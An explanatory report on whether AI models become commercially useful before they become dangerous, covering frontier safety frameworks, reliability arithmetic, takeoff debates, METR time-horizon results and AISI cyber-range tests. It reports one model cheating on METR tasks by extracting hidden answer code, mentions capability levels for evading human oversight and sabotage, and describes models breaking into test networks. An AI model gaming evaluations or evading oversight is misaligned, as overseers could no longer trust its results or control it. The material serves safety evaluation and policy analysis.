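# When AI models become commercially useful and when they become dangerous

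## What counts as useful and what counts as dangerous

A general-purpose AI model can write a payroll program, explain a laboratory protocol or search a company's network for weaknesses. People who use models at work decide when one is good enough for a real task. Evaluators, many of whom work for the companies that build the models, decide when one could help someone cause serious harm. Companies began publishing written policies for judging danger in September 2023, and twelve had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The threats that come up most often in those policies are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Each involves abilities that also have commercial uses. For instance, a model that finds flaws in software can help the software's owner fix them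 or help a thief exploit them.

Which judgement comes first matters because developers need to know when to have safeguards ready, meaning measures that reduce the risk from a capable model, such as refusals, filters, monitoring, security and limits on access. If a developer has them ready only when customers arrive, but the model was already dangerous months earlier during internal use, they come too late to prevent theft or an accident in testing. If the developer instead waits for proof of danger, thousands of firms may by then have built their work around an unguarded model, and every new filter would break something they pay for. Safeguards already interfere with legitimate cybersecurity work. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that Anthropic's generally available Claude models block most cyber work, so security professionals must apply for versions that block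 less.

### Six dates

There are at least three ways to date when a model becomes useful for a task. The earliest is usually first paid use, when somebody pays to use a model for it. This proves little, since firms pay to try things out. Another is delegated use, which begins when practitioners go from using a model as a step-by-step assistant to giving it whole tasks and checking mainly the result. The third is measured gain, when a study with a proper comparison finds that people do more or better work with the model than without it. This tends to come late, because studies take months and the models keep changing in the meantime.

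This report also uses three dates for danger. All three relate to a danger threshold, a capability level at which a developer or evaluator says a model could, without safeguards, contribute to severe harm. A precautionary flag is an evaluator's statement that it cannot rule out that a model has crossed the threshold. A confirmed crossing is a statement that the model has crossed it. Observed harm is documented real-world damage in which a model played a material part.

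The date when a model counts as useful or dangerous depends on which event is chosen as the marker. In a hypothetical timeline, a developer sells a line of models that finds flaws in software. The first customer pays in January of year 1. In June, the developer warns as a precaution that the models may have crossed a danger threshold. Security teams start delegating whole searches in October, and the developer confirms the crossing in January of year 2. Researchers measure a gain in a trial that April, and investigators trace a damaging attack to one of the models in September.

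| | Precautionary flag (June, year 1) | Confirmed crossing (January, year 2) | Observed harm (September, year 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First paid use** (January, year 1) | useful first by 5 months | useful first by 12 months | useful first by 20 months |
| **Delegated use** (October, year 1) | dangerous first by 4 months | useful first by 3 months | useful first by 11 months |
| **Measured gain** (April, year 2) | dangerous first by 10 months | dangerous first by 3 months | useful first by 5 months |

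The same events can support the claim that usefulness came 20 months before danger or that danger came ten months before usefulness, depending on which dates are compared. It helps to compare dates that rest on similar evidence. Measured gain and a confirmed crossing make a reasonable pair because both dates depend on when a test produces a result. Observed harm has no good counterpart because it requires a capable model, a person or system that misuses it, safeguards that fail, and an investigator who traces the damage back to the model. A long wait for observed harm is therefore weak evidence that a model was harmless.

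### How companies word danger thresholds

The danger dates also depend on each company's written thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a High model as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical model as one that could open unprecedented routes. In biology, according to the text that METR reproduces, a High model gives novices with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. A Critical model lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or can run the whole process of making a threat through connected equipment with no person involved. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches it if it can, without human help, either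 find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

OpenAI requires security controls while it develops a High model and safeguards against misuse before it releases the model. For a Critical model, it requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. A Critical threshold can therefore matter before any customer has judged the model useful. The framework dates from April 2025. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework to cover safeguards across training as well as deployment.

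Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, sets critical capability levels for Google DeepMind's models. Staff identify the main paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then set each level at the minimum capabilities a model would need to follow one of those paths. A model reaches the cyber level, for example, if it provides enough uplift with high-impact attacks to produce "additional expected harm at severe scale". Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with existing tools. The April 2026 version also introduced tracked capability levels, which cover harm that is significant but less than severe.

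Anthropic's system has changed the most. Its 2023 policy set out AI Safety Levels, which matched levels of capability with required protections. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, says Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. In October 2024 the company narrowed the term to mean groups of safeguards and stopped applying it to models. Anthropic rewrote the policy completely in February 2026. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and the company still listed it as current on 2 December. Anthropic now uses safety levels only to describe protections on existing models. For future models, it found a fixed list of controls too rigid and recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. It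 will not promise to meet that standard if competitors do not.

Version 3.4 has four thresholds: help with known types of chemical and biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings (systems that might pursue goals their developers did not intend), and automated research. None covers cyberattacks, although METR had listed cyber operations among the threats that an earlier version addressed. Anthropic still puts cyber safeguards on its models, but without a cyber threshold, there is no date on which a Claude model crossed one, however well the model hacks.

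Several danger thresholds also use a fixed baseline from the past. OpenAI measures High biological assistance against the tools available in 2021. Google compares its misuse levels with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses the best models of 2023 as its baseline. A practitioner choosing software instead compares the new model with whatever she used last month. A model that is no better than its predecessor may therefore be worthless as an upgrade and still be well above a danger threshold.

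In AI research, usefulness comes before danger partly because of how companies define danger. One of Google's two levels for AI research applies only once people have used a model to accelerate AI development and progress has sped up substantially compared with historical rates, so a model must be useful before it can reach that level. The other requires that a model could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities at roughly comparable cost, which a customer would also consider. Anthropic's threshold is met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation. In July 2026 the company clarified that a steady overall pace would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. A laboratory could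 therefore gain enormously from its models without reaching the threshold. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems also applies only when people already rely on them heavily. Evidence from AI research that usefulness came first therefore deserves less weight, because some of it follows from these definitions.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Most of these lines are capability thresholds, which are based on what a model can do, or help a person do, before accounting for safeguards. A risk threshold is based on how much harm to expect after accounting for safeguards, the number of users, the people who might misuse the model and the other tools available to them. A model can exceed a capability threshold but stay below a risk threshold if its safeguards work. A developer that releases a model it has rated dangerous is claiming that the safeguards keep the risk below that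 threshold.

Company documents do not clearly separate capability from risk. Google uses "expected harm", a measure of risk, in its definition of a capability level. Europe's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which METR quotes, calls for companies to define risk tiers in terms of capabilities, and allows them to add risk estimates and a model's propensities (what it tends to do, rather than what it can do).

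It is easier to determine when a model becomes capable than when it becomes dangerous. A finished model's abilities change only as people find better ways to use it, but the risk from releasing it can change overnight when someone else releases a model. Google allows its reviewers to consider whether a rival's public model has similar capabilities and weaker safeguards, since the added risk from Google's own release would then be small. This reasoning is sound about added risk, but it means that the second company to release a hazardous capability may pass a test that the first would have failed, even though total risk has risen. Anthropic also permits such arguments, but requires approval from its board and from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, when they play a major role in a decision to go ahead. It also commits to acknowledging when a model poses significant risk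 in absolute terms.

### Dangerous, or not shown to be safe

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 1 September it reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that further evaluations had led it to believe the model met the Critical threshold. OpenAI went from a precautionary flag to a confirmed crossing in 25 days because it had gathered more evidence.

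Whether a model is flagged depends on the evaluator's uncertainty as well as the model's ability. Evaluators with imprecise tests can rule out very little, so they may have to flag a model early and later find that it was nowhere near the threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway.

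Google sets alert thresholds to give early warning that a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If experts then find that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, Google may move the alert threshold. One of the levels it tracks covers stealth and situational awareness, meaning the ability to get around basic oversight and to use details of the model's own deployment. A model reaches this level when Google cannot rule out that it would significantly undermine human control, even without evidence that it would.

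A firm needs positive evidence that a model keeps good books before handing over its bookkeeping, whereas a precautionary flag requires only that danger cannot be ruled out. Comparing delegated use with a precautionary flag therefore tilts the result towards danger coming first.

### Ordinary conditions and best efforts

Practitioners and evaluators also test models under different conditions. A practitioner wants to know whether the model is worth its listed price in ordinary work, with its safeguards on, once someone has checked and corrected its output. An evaluator wants to know the most that a determined user could get the model to do. Google tries to test models with suitable scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps) and extra computing power, because outsiders may put far more effort into drawing out a capability than the company puts into assessing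 it. This is hard to do well. Anthropic acknowledged in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as taking several answers and keeping the best.

Evaluators also often switch safeguards off. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models, deliberately run without cyber safeguards, got into real computer systems. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that models in development may not have finished their safety training, so customers may never use the model that was tested.

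A model can be too unreliable for a firm to use and still be dangerous. Suppose it completes a job correctly in one try out of ten. A firm values the finished job at $100 and spends $15 of an employee's time checking each attempt. It loses $5 on the average attempt, before paying for the model, so it decides the model is not ready. An attacker attempting a break-in can tell whether it worked without paying someone to check, and can run the same model 20 times. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Legitimate users can also have the advantage, as when a programmer has good automatic tests to catch failures but an attacker must repeat weeks of laboratory work after each one.

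The two groups also assess models at different times. Google assesses a new frontier model before its first external deployment, while most practitioners can start only afterwards. Even if a model became useful and dangerous in the same week of training, the danger would probably appear in the public record first. But a developer can use a model internally before releasing it (internal deployment), so its staff may have been delegating work to the model for months without telling anyone.

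AI research is again the exception. Google does not expect other groups to put significantly more effort into machine-learning research than it does, so it may use its own progress to decide whether a model is near the critical levels in that field. The evidence that the model is dangerous then comes from the people who find it useful, and they work for the company that wants to keep using it.

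## Arguments about which should come first

The simplest reason to expect AI models to become dangerous before they become commercially useful is that a firm needs reliability, while an attacker can keep retrying. The strength of this argument depends on how many tries each user gets, how serious a mistake is, and how well success at one task predicts success at the next.

### One success or many in a row

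Let p be the probability that a model completes a task on a single try. If tries are independent, the chance of k successes in a row is pᵏ, and the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) uses pᵏ to measure the reliability of an agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks through software tools, and the chance of at least one success to measure its capability. In the paper's example, an agent that rebooks flights correctly 70% of the time has about a 97% chance of getting at least one of three tries right, but a 34.3% chance of getting all three right.

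For a weaker model the gap is much larger. At p = 0.2, one success in 20 tries is 98.8% likely, while three in a row is 0.8% likely. A user who needs only one success in 20 tries has an even chance of getting it when p is about 0.03, while a user who needs 20 good results in a row has an even chance only when p is about 0.97. If models improve gradually from the first rate to the second, they become dangerous before they become commercially useful, by however long that improvement takes. It may take a long time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports that reasoning models' reliability has improved more slowly than their accuracy.

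The argument's weak point is its assumption that p is the same for every task. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives each task its own success rate and applies the formula for at least one success to each task separately. Suppose a model averages 20% because it always completes a fifth of the tasks and never completes the rest. On a task drawn at random, its chance of at least one success in 20 tries is then 20%, and so is its chance of three successes in a row. Neither the attacker's retries nor the firm's need for consecutive successes changes the odds.

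Real models fall between these extremes. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on 507 business tasks, with 20 tries at each. The model succeeded on 46% of tries overall, but it completed 44 tasks every time and failed 77 every time. If its chance of success had been 46% on every task, it would have been unlikely to complete even one task every time, or to fail even one every time.

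Uneven success helps a firm that can find out which tasks the model handles well and delegate only those. It hurts an attacker who has one particular target in mind, because a model that cannot break into that system on the first try may never do so. An attacker who will take any victim can move on to another system. If the model can always break into a fifth of systems and never into the others, trying 20 systems chosen at random brings the chance of at least one success back to 98.8%. The retry argument therefore applies much better to indiscriminate crime than to an attack on a specific, well-defended target.

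### What a mistake costs

Counting successes leaves out what happens after a failure. Let V be the value of a success, L the loss from an error and c the cost of running the model once. The average gain from a try is pV − (1 − p)L − c, so using the model pays when

p > (L + c) / (V + L).

The figures below, in dollars, are invented.

| User | Value of a success | Average loss from an error | Cost per try | Success rate needed |
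|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm that does not check the work | 100 | 400 | 20 | 0.84 |
| Firm whose check misses one error in ten | 100 | 40 | 35 | 0.54 |
| Firm whose check catches every error | 100 | 0 | 35 | 0.35 |
| Attacker | 100 | 5 | 1 | 0.06 |

Checking costs the firm $15 per attempt but still lowers the success rate the model needs to be worth using from 84% to 35%, because the firm loses only the wasted attempt when someone catches an error. With these numbers, a model that succeeds between 6% and 35% of the time is worth using only for the attacker, among the users in the table. This is the most defensible form of the argument that danger comes first, because it requires only that the attacker loses less when the model gets something wrong, not that the attacker is cleverer or the hazardous task is easier.

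But the range depends heavily on the inputs, and it can close or even reverse. If automatic tests like those programmers use reduce the firm's total cost per try to $6, its bar falls to 0.06 as well. A spy whose failed break-in alerts the target, on the other hand, might lose $100 rather than $5, which would raise the spy's bar to about 0.51. The spy would then need a more reliable model than a firm with a good checker.

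Two other assumptions are questionable. The formula compares using the model with doing nothing, but most firms have employees and most skilled attackers have tools, so V should be the gain over the next best option. The table also uses the same success rate for everyone, as if a model that does the books correctly 20% of the time would also break into a bank 20% of the time. The hazardous task is usually harder, and the argument that models become useful before they become dangerous starts from that difference.

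### Harms that need every step to work

Many serious harms take several steps, all of which must succeed. If a plan has five independent steps, each with a 60% chance of success, the whole plan has about a 7.8% chance (0.6⁵). But a model that gives an office worker a usable draft 60% of the time is already worth paying for. Some harms also allow few attempts, because materials run out or a failure draws attention, whereas an employee can usually reject a draft and ask for another. And some harms need materials and hands-on skill that a model cannot supply. If the chance of acquiring a material is 5%, the plan's chance of success is at most 5%, however good the model's advice on everything else.

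On this argument, models should be useful in biology for years before they help a novice make a weapon. The argument is good where its assumptions hold, but retries weaken it quickly. Someone who makes 20 independent attempts at the entire five-step plan has about an 80% chance of completing it at least once. Someone who can check each step and try it up to three times before moving on has a 72% chance of completing the plan in a single pass. Retries help more when the person learns quickly that a step has failed. An intruder in a computer network finds out almost at once whether a stolen password works, but someone doing laboratory work may wait weeks for a result and still not know which step went wrong. So the argument is much more reassuring about biology than about cyberattacks, even when the two plans have the same number of steps.

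The argument also assumes that the person starts with nothing. A trained team with a laboratory may already be able to do four of the five steps and need the model's help with only one. Models may therefore become useful well before they make novices dangerous, but only slightly before they make experts more dangerous, or even after.

Legitimate users also face long chains of steps. A firm that hands a model a five-step project and looks only at the final result has the same 7.8% chance of success as the attacker. The argument therefore supports the claim that models can help with single steps before they can cause serious harm, but it gives much less reason to think that firms can delegate whole projects to them before then.

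Another difficulty is that the chance of completing a chain rises steeply as the success rate per step improves. When that rate goes from 0.6 to 0.9, a user who needs only single steps gets a model that succeeds 50% more often, while the five-step plan becomes more than seven times as likely to succeed, going from 7.8% to 59%. A model could therefore be commercially useful and fairly harmless for a long time, then become dangerous within one or two releases. A long record of safe use would give its developer little warning.

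### When the skill is the same

In some kinds of work, such as finding flaws in software, the useful skill and the dangerous skill are the same. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a general reason to expect this overlap in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a revised version of his 2022 essay. He argues that the methods training finds most easily for problems people want solved will also work on problems they would rather leave unsolved. For example, he says, nobody can build a system that is able to drive red cars but not blue ones. Training a model to refuse certain requests changes who can use the skill but does not remove it.

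If this is right, scores on useful and hazardous tests should rise together, and any gap between the dates when models become useful and dangerous should come from who gets access, how evaluators test, or the consequences of mistakes. That gap can still be sizeable. For example, a success rate of 0.2 on both kinds of task would be above the attacker's threshold in the table but below every firm's.

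Defending software may also require more skill at finding flaws than attacking it does. Suppose a program has ten serious flaws and a model finds each one with probability 0.8, independently. The chance that the owner finds all ten is about 11%, while an attacker is almost certain to find at least one. The reliability argument therefore applies even when both sides are doing the same task. However, if both sides use the same model, they will tend to find the same flaws, so an owner who searches first and repairs the results leaves an attacker with much less to find. Whether the shared skill favours the owner or the attacker could then depend mostly on who gets to use it first.

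The claim that AI models become useful and dangerous at the same time may hold for some pairs of tasks, but it doesn't hold for whole fields. Finding a software flaw to fix it is very similar to finding one to exploit it, so there may be no gap between when models can do each. Writing a payroll program and breaking into a hardened network are much less alike, although both count as software work. Comparing the first useful program with the first dangerous attack will therefore show that usefulness came first, perhaps by years.

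### Whether economic impact comes before decisive danger

The best-known dispute over which comes first is about AI systems powerful enough to overwhelm human control, and what the world will look like just before they exist. People in this debate call the transition to such systems "takeoff".

In 2018 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend), argued that weaker AI will transform the economy before any AI can have a decisive effect. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would be unprecedented.

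He argues that before developers have an extremely capable AI, they will probably have one that is slightly worse. That system would still be enormously valuable, and developers want valuable systems, so they would build and sell it. A second argument is that investors would fund the weaker system first because it would be profitable. If somebody can raise a certain sum to train a system that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would have been worth spending half as much on one that could merely transform it.

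The standard objection is that a slightly worse mind can be far less useful. Chimpanzee brains are biologically close to human brains, but chimpanzees have had far less effect on the world. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, whereas companies select AI systems for usefulness all the time. A quality that someone is deliberately improving tends to improve smoothly.

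Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that the comparison still shows that a modest change in design can produce abilities that generalize much more widely. He compared self-improving AI to a nuclear reaction, in which nearly identical designs can have very different results. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads on average to 0.999 new ones, but grows without limit if the figure is 1.001. He added that economic statistics are a poor warning signal because regulation and bureaucracy hold back most uses. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little when approval takes much longer.

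Christiano seems right that intermediate systems will exist and that people will pay for them. His argument is weaker where it infers a particular amount of economic impact from their existence. If developers pass through the intermediate range in a few months, customers will not have time to reorganize around these systems, which may barely raise world output. Christiano has never treated his conclusion as certain. He once put the chance of a fast takeoff, by his own definition, at about 30%. According to a second-hand report in a comment on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, he later considered a slow takeoff only 40% likely.

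Supporters of the slow view have tried to settle the matter with revenue. They suppose that someone who holds the fast view spreads their expectations evenly, on a logarithmic scale, over annual AI revenues before takeoff of $10 million to $10 trillion, a range of six factors of ten. Once revenue reaches $1 billion without a takeoff, a third of that range is ruled out, and the odds should shift towards slow takeoff by a factor of 1 ÷ (2/3), or 1.5. At $100 billion the factor is 3. The arithmetic is correct, but critics reject the premise. Someone who believes that today's kind of AI will level off, and that a different kind will cause the takeoff, has made no prediction about today's revenue. Growing sales are then good evidence that current systems are useful, but weaker evidence about how much warning those systems will give before a takeoff.

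Christiano's position is also easy to apply too broadly. He expects very large economic effects to come before decisive danger. That is compatible with a model helping criminals long before world output doubles over a four-year period, so he would not be refuted if a model were confirmed to have crossed a cyber threshold during ordinary growth.

### Whether a system can protect people without endangering them

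*AGI Ruin* sets a higher bar for usefulness. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match or exceed people across most intellectual work. Yudkowsky expects that soon after one developer can build an AGI capable of destroying the world, others will be able to as well, and he guesses that there will be five more within two years. A safe system would then be no help if the others could still build dangerous ones. To meet his bar, it must be capable of a "pivotal use", an action big enough to stop anyone else from building a lethal system.

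He argues that no AI too weak to be dangerous could do this, because if one could, people could probably do it already without AI. A sponge, at the extreme, is perfectly safe but protects nobody. His example of a powerful enough task is destroying every graphics processor (the chips that run AI) in the world, which he does not recommend and says slightly overstates the power required. An AI that could do this would have to operate in the open world against people trying to stop it, and it could kill them too. It would be safe only if its builders had succeeded in giving it goals that did not lead it to kill people.

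In this argument, the protectors are the ones who need reliability. They have to get alignment right on the first critical try, because a bad enough failure would leave nobody to learn from it. They also can't practise a task like destroying the world's chips, because people would notice the failed attempts. Disaster, by contrast, requires only one developer to fail. If six developers each had an independent 10% chance of causing it (an invented figure), the chance that at least one would is 47%.

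These arguments are compatible with AI becoming commercially useful before it becomes lethal. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, a written exchange with the researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky says he is "pretty fine" with AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, before the world ends, so such a proof would not be evidence against his view. Ngo goes further and expects systems that are better than people at programming, many office jobs and many kinds of scientific research while present trends continue. This prediction comes closer to testing their disagreement, although even if it came true, it would not show whether such systems can protect anyone.

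The argument is strongest if protection has to come from one decisive act, and much weaker if protection can build up gradually. For example, models could repair software, watch other models for misbehaviour or speed up alignment research, and each of these could help before any single system was powerful enough to take over. Yudkowsky answers that these gains do not stop the next developer from building such a system. This seems to be the main point in dispute, and it is partly a political question of whether governments and companies would use better tools and clearer warnings to restrain one another.

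Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, expects useful research help to come first. He thinks AI systems will soon be able to propose ideas, notice problems with them and suggest changes, and that they will make small contributions of this kind well before they can double the pace of AI research. Readers of the forum LessWrong argued over the same point in *Can we get an AI to do our alignment homework for us*. One called it trivially true that any truly dangerous AI is intelligent enough to solve alignment. In this reader's view, the harder question is whether people could safely get it to do so before solving alignment themselves.

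A participant on the more hopeful side accepted most of this. He expected that by the time models are dangerous enough to threaten human survival, they will also be capable of being very useful, though misalignment could make them hard to use. He disagreed with pessimists who think that models will already be wildly superhuman and dangerous when they first become useful. If abilities grow fairly continuously, that belief implies an earlier stage when models are dangerous in some ways but not yet very useful. Anyone who doubts there will be such a stage should expect a period when models can help with safety and people can still control them.

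Another answer in the same discussion describes every possible AI by how capable it is and how difficult it is to align. Researchers can reliably align only the easier ones, though that limit may rise with time. The plan of using AI to solve alignment works if at least one system is both within the limit and capable enough to help align a slightly stronger one, which can then help with the next. This helps distinguish two ways the plan could fail. No such system may exist, or developers may move past it too quickly. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* raises the second concern, pointing to the difficulty of stopping at a system that can do research by itself but is not yet much more competent than people. Models could then become useful before they became dangerous, as Christiano expects, but not long enough before to do much good.

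### Whether organizations set the pace

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that the abilities of models will determine when they become useful or dangerous. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes the invention of new AI methods from the making of products, the decision to adopt them and their spread through the economy, and holds that different factors limit the speed of each stage. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect transformative effects to take decades. They treat highly consequential tasks separately because safety concerns slow the spread of AI there. A hospital, for example, will not deploy a diagnostic system merely because it scored well on a test.

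Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still emphasize organizations, though they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. In their example from medicine, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years, so the next question is whether testing can become faster. They think many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics wrongly assume that a sufficiently intelligent system would easily remove such obstacles. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they favour making society more resilient over relying on alignment alone.

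This view predicts a long delay between when a model can do a job and when most organizations delegate the job to it. Its implications for danger are less clear. A hospital has to arrange contracts, train staff and satisfy regulators before using a model, while a thief can start the same day. If organizations hold AI back, they may delay its benefits more than its misuse, and danger would come first even if the model were equally good at both. But large harms usually need organization too. An extortion gang has to choose victims, negotiate and move money, and a weapons programme needs buildings, equipment and people who keep quiet. The view fits best with misuse by individuals coming early, and both broad economic benefits and the most demanding harms coming later.

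Yudkowsky agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that institutions slow the useful applications of AI, but he reaches nearly the opposite conclusion because he expects a sufficiently powerful system to act without waiting for anyone's approval. They reject that picture and believe that people can keep control of AI as a tool. Both sides predict slow adoption, so evidence of it cannot decide between them. Evidence about whether AI systems can cause serious harm without the support of human organizations would be far more informative.

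Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and its performance on open-ended ones. This suggests predicting the order by how easily a task's results can be verified, rather than by field. A programmer with automatic tests and an intruder trying passwords both learn quickly whether they have succeeded, so models should become useful to both early. Designing a new research programme or a new kind of weapon involves long stretches in which nobody can tell whether the work is going well, so models should be slower to help with either. If that is correct, the large gaps between usefulness and danger will appear where either the useful task or the hazardous one is easy to verify, but not both.

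## Benchmarks of useful work and of hazardous capability

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Evaluators often run benchmarks of useful work and of hazardous abilities on the same models, so comparing the results is an obvious way to investigate whether usefulness or danger comes first. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a hardened test network on all 12 of its attempts. But Hong found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that Astra and five other models, given real work from the research group Epoch AI, all fell short of the standard the group expects of its employees. These results suggest that danger came first, though the two tests differ in tasks, conditions and standards of success, and the order varies by field.

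### How long a task a model can finish

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human expert time, that the model is expected to complete in half its attempts. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. The model attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating its chance of success to the task's length. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long the model works, and models are usually several times faster than people at tasks they can do.

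If h is the 50% horizon and t is the length of a task, the curve has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where b determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. For GPT-5, from August 2025, the 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and the 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two figures imply that b is about 0.81, and the other rows below follow from the curve.

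| Success rate the user needs | Longest task GPT-5 could handle |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 34 hours |
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 95% | about 4 minutes |
| 99% | about 30 seconds |

The same model could handle tasks that take a person most of a working week if the user accepts one success in ten, but only half-minute tasks if the user needs 99 in 100. The extreme rows are rough, and METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks. A user also can't reach the top row just by trying each task ten times. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third, so retries would have helped only with the rest.

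Horizons then grew so fast that METR had few tasks long enough to measure them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Only five of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

In June, METR (2026) could not give a firm time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often. In one task it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. Metavert gives a horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those runs are excluded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. A customer should use the lowest figure, because a model that cheats on a task hasn't done the work. Someone assessing hacking ability would see the cheating as evidence of skill, but not as evidence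 that the model could do 270 hours of honest work.

METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Models did worse when the work needed judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

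The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the older data and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human times were systematically too long or too short. If horizons double every four months, an error of that size would shift the date at which models reached any given horizon by almost five months.

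*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier for models than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases in length.

A larger discrepancy appears when models do real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons projected from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google published on their staff's use of models. At 80% success, the projections were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Five doublings make a factor of 32, so if horizons double every four months, the gap equals about 20 months of progress, enough to reverse many claims about which threshold came first.

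This is partly because of the tasks, which METR describes as self-contained, with clear success criteria and little need for background. They therefore resemble work for a new hire or a freelancer more than the job of someone who knows the project. METR also found that models perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it.

### Attacks on simulated networks

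The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests AI models' hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* describes how a newer version of Mythos Preview later finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. That version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10.

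AISI acknowledges that these ranges had no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alerts. The tests therefore measure how often a model can get in when nobody is trying to stop it. In the cost formula for using a model, they set the attacker's loss from a mistake at zero.

AISI then built harder ranges. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organizations on cyber defence, reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy contained no weak path for models to find. AISI published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Of the runs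 they completed, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12.

The median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Constantin, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

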